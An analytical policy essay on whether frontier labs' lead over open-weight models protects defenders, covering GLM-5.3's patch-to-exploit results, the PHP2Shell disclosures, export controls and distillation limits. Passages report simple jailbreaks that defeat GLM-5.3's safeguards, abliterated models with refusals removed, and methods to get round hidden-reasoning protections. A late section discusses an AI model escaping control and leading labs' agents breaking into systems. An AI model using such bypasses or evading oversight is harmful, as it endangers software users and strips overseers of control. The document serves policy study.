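GLM-5.3 does less well on broader measures. The lag given earlier for its hacking ability, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with closed models from before Mythos Preview. Some of its apparent skill at finding flaws may also come from memory. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, according to Help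 Net Security. Irregular has seen closed models do this too.

The evidence supports the claim that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview in attacking one component of one browser, but not that it equalled Mythos Preview at hacking in general or that it equalled Mythos 5.

How useful a model is to an attacker depends on its safeguards as well as its capabilities. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

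In June, before GLM-5.3 came out, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint call to action on AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the five governments no longer believed anyone could restrict such abilities to people with good intentions.

### What happened in October

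Five major security problems became public between 16 and 23 October, and commentators began to speak of "Black October". The most widely discussed was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. They could let an outsider take control of a web server.

Defenders found the PHP flaws with the help of closed AI models. Sundararajan's *Black October* explains that the security company Calif used OpenAI's models through its Patch the Planet programme, and that Google-owned Wiz used its own models. People had suspected since 2004 that such attacks might be possible, but nobody had managed to build one. Calif had working attacks in early August, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which summarises reports by WIRED and the Guardian.

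The fix came out on 21 October, about 11 weeks later. By then the details had leaked. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October and doesn't know how the attacker got them so early. After the announcement, the internet company Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes and eventually millions. It had switched on protection for its customers about nine hours before the announcement, so the early warning did help them. Others had to wait for the fix, which at first did not cover older versions of PHP. Volunteers did much of the repair work.

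Successful attacks were much rarer than attempts. On 24 October WIRED reported that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, knew of none. Two days later the security company Dream reported that attackers had taken over 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* explains that the total stayed low because an attack built for one server rarely works on the next. The contents of each server's memory are arranged differently, so the attacker has to adapt the attack each time.

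Precautions had a cost too. The British government took 32 of its services offline, mostly to be safe while it installed updates.

Palo Alto Networks had been a member of Glasswing and had claimed that the leading models did a year's worth of security testing for it in under three weeks. But its firewalls contain PHP, and a company that searches its own code can still depend on a component that someone else has not yet fixed.

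AI didn't cause everything reported in October, which included a compromise of a backup program's update servers that had begun in April. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* also points out that a rise in recorded flaws doesn't by itself mean more successful attacks.

### When a fix gives the flaw away

Fixing software can create a new danger for a few days. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of a security fix before it sends the finished update to users. Until the update arrives, anyone who reads the code can try to work out the flaw and use it to attack them. This interval, called the patch gap, used to be of little use to most attackers because the work took rare skill and a lot of time.

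In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. Using only information public at the time of each release, the model built successful attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each, and the fastest took 12. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise, and none of the companies that served them the model, including Z.ai, blocked it.

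Despite the low price, the Epoch AI group spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the target. It spent about the same amount on Google's Chrome, where every attack failed. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

The result from Ament and colleagues complicates the head-start argument. Programmes like Glasswing produce many fixes, and each published fix gives attackers a hint they can use until users have the update. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to turn a fix into an attack. A defender who finds flaws faster than users receive the fixes may therefore leave some people worse off for a while. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to go out, and shortening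 the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

Shortly before the October disclosures, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and favours open models, published a short argument headed "Open-weight Mythos in April would've been fine?" He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview frightening, and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. He thought that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, there would have been more break-ins, but they would have accelerated existing trends rather than created a new kind of disaster.

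In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) quoted the warnings he was discussing. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had expected "chaos". Anthropic had written that the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" once such abilities spread.

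Lambert still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains its software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He also thought he should have given more credit to people who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He had already admitted in April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that a Mythos-level open model was a harder case for him than earlier scares.

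He was right that September was quieter than the strongest warnings implied, but we can't infer from that what would have happened in April. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, defenders had been using Mythos Preview to search for flaws for nearly five months. September may have been quiet because their work had removed the easiest targets, because the danger had been exaggerated from the start, or because GLM-5.3 was weaker than Mythos Preview outside a few tests, as Barry's index suggests. A month is also a short time for criminals to take up a new tool.

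A better test would compare software that defenders had searched thoroughly with software that they had not, but there is little evidence of this kind. Mythos Preview found almost nothing left to fix in curl. Many flaws remained in Firefox, even though Mozilla had used Mythos Preview and rated it as good as elite security researchers. GLM-5.3 could still attack Firefox in October. In early November, OpenAI used a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find another 81 serious flaws in Firefox and built working attacks for 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux, according to The Indian Express.

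Fixing most of a program's flaws may still leave it vulnerable. Suppose an attacker's model finds ten of the flaws at random, and any one that still works is enough for a break-in. If defenders have fixed 80 per cent of all the flaws, the attacker has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one they missed. If they have fixed 99 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent. Defenders have better odds when an attack needs several flaws in a row. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, after Ament and colleagues reported it, which should make similar attacks harder.

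### Open models, closed models and the defenders' own searches

People trying to help used closed models to find the PHP flaws, and most of the October disclosures did not come from open models. Hacktron tested how well models could adapt the PHP attack to a new server. Leading closed models did it within hours, while the open models it tried failed. On that task, the leaders' head start was still protecting people in late October, although Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

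There are a few signs that attackers are using open tools. In August, Axios reported that Dream had found that somebody used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack happened before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Dream also found signs of AI-assisted tools on the computers of the group that took over the 24 firewalls, but it had no direct evidence that AI wrote the attack itself, and no public information indicates which model the group used.

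Open models have also helped defenders. Z.ai says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. Epoch AI's review mentions a claim by the security company AISLE that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, both attackers and defenders outside Glasswing had more capable tools than Anthropic's announcement suggested.

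The lack of known attacks with GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that there were none, because nobody monitors a downloaded model and the victim usually can't tell which model an attacker used. Public evidence therefore tends to understate what attackers do with open models, by an unknown amount.

The case supports a modest version of the head-start argument. Defenders used the lead to find thousands of flaws, and they fixed some of them before a comparable open model appeared. The lead was too short to clean up software as large as Firefox, and it did little for organisations that install updates slowly. Defenders may get another head start with each new generation of models, since OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers first, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. These head starts help only while the leaders stay ahead and keep sharing their best models with defenders.

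### Why biology is a harder case

Software is close to the ideal case for a head start, because one developer can write a fix and send it to hundreds of millions of machines within days. Protecting people from a new virus takes much longer. Researchers published the genetic sequence of the virus behind Covid-19 in January 2020, and the first regulators authorised a fully tested vaccine in December. That was extraordinarily fast, but eleven months is still longer than any recent estimate of the lag between leading and open-weight models. Most of the world then had to wait for doses.

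The vaccine developers also knew which virus they were dealing with. A company that learns its model could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't know which weapon an attacker would choose. Defences that work against many diseases, such as cleaner indoor air or stocks of good masks, take years to put in place.

The danger is also harder to notice. Developers can try out a cyberattack on a test computer, but nobody can safely check a model's advice on weapons by following it to the end. A company may warn of the danger too early, or discover it only when the head start is half over.

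An attacker in biology needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill that a hacker doesn't. These obstacles may delay harm for longer than the leaders' head start does, but having a better model doesn't help defenders extend that delay much. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* considers human misuse of open models more troubling than the chance of one escaping control, and takes Claude Fable's quick refusals of biology questions as a sign of how worried Anthropic is. The refusals show only that Anthropic is worried, and the company could be overestimating or underestimating the risk. Even if Lambert is right about hacking, a quiet month after the release of GLM-5.3 can't settle what would follow the release of a model with dangerous knowledge of biology.

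### Could stronger models contain one that nobody controls?

The head-start argument also applies to models that pursue aims of their own. Astral Codex Ten says closed models have been about six months ahead of open ones for several years. If the leading developers learn to make their models reliably do what people want, and a careless developer later releases a dangerous one, the leaders' models will have had six months to warn people and plan a response. According to the article, defence should still have the advantage after that.

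Neither Glasswing nor the October disclosures tested this, because in every known case a person had set the models to work. How reassuring the argument is depends on questions nobody can answer yet.

It is unclear how much a six-month lead would help defenders. If the hacking trend described earlier holds, their models could handle tasks about twice as long as the escaped model could. That should help a great deal in protecting one well-run data centre, but less in protecting every neglected computer on the internet, any of which might host an escaped model. Optimists can reply that defenders would also have far more chips, and would only need to stop the escaped model from growing, not find every copy.

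A stronger model also doesn't help a defender who can't get it to respond, as Hugging Face found with the leading US models in July.

People disagree most about whether the leaders' own models will be trustworthy. Astral Codex Ten admits that nobody knows how to ensure this. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the year's break-ins by the leaders' own agents on badly built test environments. He thinks companies could have avoided these flaws by following security standards that are years old, and he does not think the models outsmarted anybody. If he is right, the leaders can fix the problem with ordinary engineering and would be fairly well placed to contain somebody else's model. Those who see the same incidents as early signs of models ignoring what people want have less reason to rely on one model to guard against another.

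The argument also assumes that the uncontrolled model comes from a follower. Leaders reach most new abilities first, so the first model able to escape and stay free may well be one of theirs. The developer would then have no stronger model to use against it, and the lead that was supposed to protect everyone else would instead give the escaped model an advantage of months over them.

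## What could slow the spread or make it safer?

A head start protects more people if it lasts longer or if the developers who catch up are more careful. Governments and leading companies have put much of their effort into extending the head start by trying to keep methods, chips, model outputs and weights from developers who are behind. The strictest of these measures restrict companies based on nationality, not on how careful they are.

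### Keeping methods secret

Secrecy has delayed strong followers only briefly, as OpenAI found with o1. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how ideas get out. Researchers write blog posts and talk at parties in San Francisco, spies steal secrets, and suppliers sell followers the same datasets and practice environments that the leaders bought, often far more cheaply a few months later. The article calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to face less wind.

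A leader can also hold back the finished model so that followers can't learn from its answers, but then outsiders can't check the model either. Keeping methods secret also makes outside checks harder. Outside researchers could look for Muon's side effects because its inventors and Moonshot had published how it works.

### Limiting access to chips

US export rules have long kept the most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, but those companies could apparently rent time on the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

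A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to advanced chips by companies headquartered in China. Suppliers need a licence to send these chips to any data centre in the world that gives such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit applies to a single site or several linked ones, and it can also cover chips already installed.

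An Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 chips. With that many, a company could repeat the 147,000 chip-hours of training behind DeepSeek's R1 models in about eight days. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs so far used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A run of that size would take about two years on 760 chips if they averaged 40 per cent of their rated speed. The rule should therefore hinder the pre-training of new flagship models much more than the post-training that has recently added most of the hacking ability.

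VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was behind schedule and that the rule could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing could increase the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Both predictions are anonymous, and the rule can't explain much of GLM-5.5's original delay, because a model due in November would have needed most of its training before the rule took effect. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

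The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau that issued the rule had earlier advised that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and had backed a bill that would have given it more authority.

The main drawback of chip controls for the United States may come later. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap to widen at first, but that the Chinese industry could end up less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Chip controls also do nothing about American followers such as xAI, which got a lower safety grade than Z.ai in July, or about anyone who downloads a finished model.

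### Limiting distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, look for attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that customers send back. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these steps cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning 54 per cent of the time and now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. The companies reported these results themselves, and neither result measures how much the steps limited the abilities of followers' models.

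Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new protections. Resellers offer access to Claude through computers outside China, and some sell their customers' questions and the answers they receive as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

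The protections probably work worst for programming, the skill most closely related to hacking. An agent writing software often makes its edits and runs its commands on the customer's machine, where the customer can record them. A follower can check the code by running tests, then add its own reinforcement learning, without seeing the hidden reasoning.

A government could go further and cut off foreign users. The US government did this on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone, according to *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026). The order alarmed foreign governments that had considered relying on American AI. A group of security specialists asked the administration to reverse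 it, arguing that such models were very good at finding flaws but not uniquely good at it.

### Protecting the weights

Stronger security is easier to justify than most of these measures because it keeps thieves out without taking anything away from ordinary users. One precaution is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. Because a model's weights are far larger than its answers, a limit can slow the copying of weights while still letting answers through. If a company let out only one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than a month to copy a 2.8-terabyte model such as Kimi K3, giving the company that long to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to use such limits. They slow the work of the company's own staff, and they don't help if the thief is an employee who can change them.

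A US rule from January 2025 would have restricted exports of the weights of certain closed models, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported. The Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Neither security measures nor such a rule affects weights that a developer chooses to publish.

### Setting conditions for publishing weights

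A safety condition has to apply before a model's release and cover more than whether the model refuses harmful requests. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Catherine Flick of the University of Staffordshire discusses "abliterated" models, which somebody has altered to remove their refusals. Many are available on Hugging Face. Removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable, so a developer can estimate the danger before release by testing what its model can do when it complies with every request.

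There is some evidence that attackers use open-weight models. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The finding doesn't show how much the model added to what the hackers could already do, or whether keeping the model closed would have stopped them.

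A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Knowledge of dangerous biological viruses should be easier to leave out than hacking skill, because people rarely need that knowledge for ordinary work. According to The Indian Express, Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect older systems that receive little attention, but a model that is worse at attacking software may also be less useful to defenders doing this work.

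### Sharing safety methods

Safety methods could spread the way training methods do if leading developers published their tests for dangerous abilities and their studies of side effects. There is a small sign that ideas about safety already spread: ByteDance's new safety group is called "Alignment & Preparedness", terms familiar from American laboratories.

Sharing safety methods has risks, because some also make models more useful. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models do what people want, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A detailed description of a filter can also help an attacker get around it. Most tests and containment methods are less risky to share. But a follower that doesn't want to spend staff time on safety can ignore everything the leaders publish, which is the main argument for binding rules.

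### Which developers the rules reach

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, including open-weight ones |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers, on terms similar to California's |
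| White House accord | Voluntary | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| China's draft export controls | Consultation closed on 15 November, interim registration in force | Exporters of listed Chinese technologies |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, test it against attacks, protect it and report serious incidents. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties but not from these. The largest Chinese models are above the threshold, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, is below it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of what it can do. Critics say the Act delays access to the newest models for the EU's 450 million citizens.

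California's law has a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations. A developer above it must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. One with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law makes no exception for open weights, but it probably doesn't yet apply to any Chinese open-weight model, because ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model estimated to be above the threshold as of 20 October.

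Any fixed compute threshold tends to miss followers. One estimate discussed earlier is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability 16-fold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ a year from now. The leader would have duties in California and Europe, but a follower that matched its model a year later would be below both thresholds, even though the follower's model would be just as dangerous.

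The White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to AP. Meta and xAI, two followers with poor safety grades, signed it, but no Chinese or European developer did, and no court can enforce it.

Amodei wants governments to require every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a partly private regulator modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* reports that he thinks other countries would join if the United States went first. Such a regulator could reach some foreign followers through the companies that host their models. Z.ai, for example, sells access through Amazon's cloud service.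 The regulator couldn't reach someone running a private copy.

### China's argument about openness

Chinese companies have gained customers and trust abroad by publishing their models' weights, and their government has encouraged it. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, President Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", but he also warned about AI's rapid advance (The Wire China, 2026). A week earlier, Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, had told the South China Morning Post that Beijing might come to see open models with Mythos-like abilities as too dangerous to release (Shen, 2026).

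In October the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) gives the details. The draft would ban the export of AI that generates malicious code and evades detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporters would need a licence for AI tools that find software flaws above a set standard. They would also need one for the weights and source code of any model that meets at least one of these tests:

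- Its training took 10²⁶ operations or more.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that include its weights).
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities.

The second and third tests catch followers that a compute threshold misses. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, already have more than 2 trillion parameters. But a developer could keep its model just below that size, and ranking bodies often disagree about the top ten.

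Openly published technology is exempt, even from the ban on attack tools, and exporters of open-source technology might also get licences automatically. This gives developers a reason to publish powerful models before the rules become final, as ChinaTalk notes. A safety rule should discourage that. It is unclear whether publishing new weights would count as an export. The interim registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

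China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Several of the controls seem mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property, according to ChinaTalk's analysis. Either aim could lead to fewer open models. Alibaba has already released its latest flagship model without weights. In November, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become good enough to do harm. The draft controls still leave plenty of room for openness, and Beijing doesn't seem to have decided how much openness it wants.

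### Who gains from warnings about open models?

OpenAI and Anthropic warn about open-weight models and also lose customers to them. Max von Thun, the director of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of these worries are genuine but that the companies are commercially vulnerable and have few lasting advantages over cheaper rivals. He fears that governments will let them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke of King's College London finds the timing of the calls for pacing "very suspicious" because they came just as Chinese models were undercutting American prices.

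Companies have cited safety and competition with China for commercial ends before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology firms have invoked competition with China since 2018 to argue for less regulation and more government contracts. The same companies now invoke it to support chip controls.

Still, a motive is a reason to check a claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. SaferAI and the British government's AISI don't sell closed models, and their tests found weak safeguards in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Tencent and Moonshot, which publish weights, reduced their own models' hacking skills. Nvidia has a financial interest in open-weight models, because it sells more chips if anyone can run a good model on them. Von Thun's objection is strongest as an argument against letting Anthropic and OpenAI write the rules, and it does little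 to show that open-weight models are safe.

Open models also have benefits that a rule could remove. Because any company with servers can offer them, competition pushes their price towards the cost of the computing. Customers can adapt them and keep their data in-house. They also protect countries that worry about losing access to foreign models, which June's order showed can happen overnight. The Economist recommends that countries build data centres partly so that they could switch to open-weight models if a foreign supplier cut them off. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that China's draft creates similar uncertainty for Indian businesses that depend on Chinese models.

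The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a way to keep these benefits. Leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. The institute recommends granting this protection on condition that they regularly publish capable open-weight models, after independent risk evaluations. It wants American models to replace Chinese ones, which by April 2026 handled more than 45 per cent of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

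One argument for the exchange is that an open-weight model needn't be badly protected. In a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. CAISI suggests that DeepSeek's weakness may be deliberate, though the results would be the same if DeepSeek had put less work into safety.

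The exchange would answer part of von Thun's objection, because the public would get something in return for letting competitors cooperate. It would not slow the spread of abilities and could speed it up, since every follower could build on the published models. The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be good enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. If the best Chinese open model is six months behind the best American models at hacking, the Americans would have to publish a model less than six months old to beat it at hacking. The proposal looks safer for models that compete on price and general usefulness.

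### How large a lead would be enough?

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a certain level of ability come into existence. Amodei thinks the United States and other democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China, because if they slow down more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that the democracies should avoid squandering their advantage in computing power.

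Estimates of the current lead are fairly close. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's average of about seven months and adds two more, because American companies often use new models internally before releasing them. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months.

The American lead might be about twice as long if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should put them 13 months ahead, and that distillation lets Chinese companies close about half of that gap. Under the earlier lag formula, a 13-month lead would mean that the cost of matching a model falls about 13-fold a year. If it fell only 4-fold, the same difference in computing power would produce a two-year lead, and followers would be getting far more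 help than the institute assumes.

If Chinese companies carry on at full speed, Amodei's rule allows less delay than his own plan calls for. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, but a seven-month lead allows only seven months of delay. If the American companies worked at half speed, for instance, they would lose half a month of their lead every month. After 14 months the lead would be gone, and they would be seven months behind where they would otherwise have been.

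The leaders can delay for longer if followers slow down when they do. Suppose half of a follower's speed comes from learning from the leaders. When the leaders drop to half speed, the follower drops to three quarters, so the lead shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month and lasts 28 months. The leaders could then delay by 14 months in total, which is within Amodei's range. Nobody has measured how much of a follower's speed comes from the leaders, but that share matters as much as the size of the lead.

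ChinaTalk argues on similar grounds that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Giving up computing power would shorten the lead less than it seems, because each step in ability takes a multiple of the computing used for the last one. If American laboratories halved their computing power, their computing advantage would fall from 16 times to 8 times, but by the formula the 13-month lead would shrink by only a quarter. Holding finished models back for six months might not shorten the lead, because Chinese companies would wait six months longer for models to learn from. The delay would give testers more time, but it wouldn't slow progress inside the leading laboratories.

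Qian disputes that a larger lead would make Americans willing to slow down. On a visit to Washington, she asked people who wanted a larger lead how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Some public statements support her, because they make it hard to see how large a lead would make slowing down safe. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*), and his former AI adviser David Sacks said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts".

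She also thinks Americans misread evidence of Chinese strength:

- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips.
- Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.
- China is supposed to have more data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and companies there have little reason to share what they hold.

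These are good replies to the claim that China is about to overtake the United States, but they don't show that China would stay behind if American companies slowed down for a year or two. Her point about electricity also depends on China staying short of chips, and that shortage is partly due to the export controls that Amodei supports.

To make his case, Amodei would need to say how large a lead would get the companies to slow down, and show that they wouldn't use a larger lead to go faster. Anthropic's six-week delay partly supports him, because the company was willing to give up some of its lead without waiting for a larger one. Qian would need to show that Chinese progress would slow along with American progress, or that losing part of the lead would do little harm. The results so far don't settle either point, because no American slowdown has lasted long enough to show how Chinese developers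 would respond.

Amodei's third step is to seek an agreement with China, which would make the size of the lead less important. But Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual agreement. A larger American lead might make that threat more credible, but it would also give China more reason to refuse any deal that preserves the lead.
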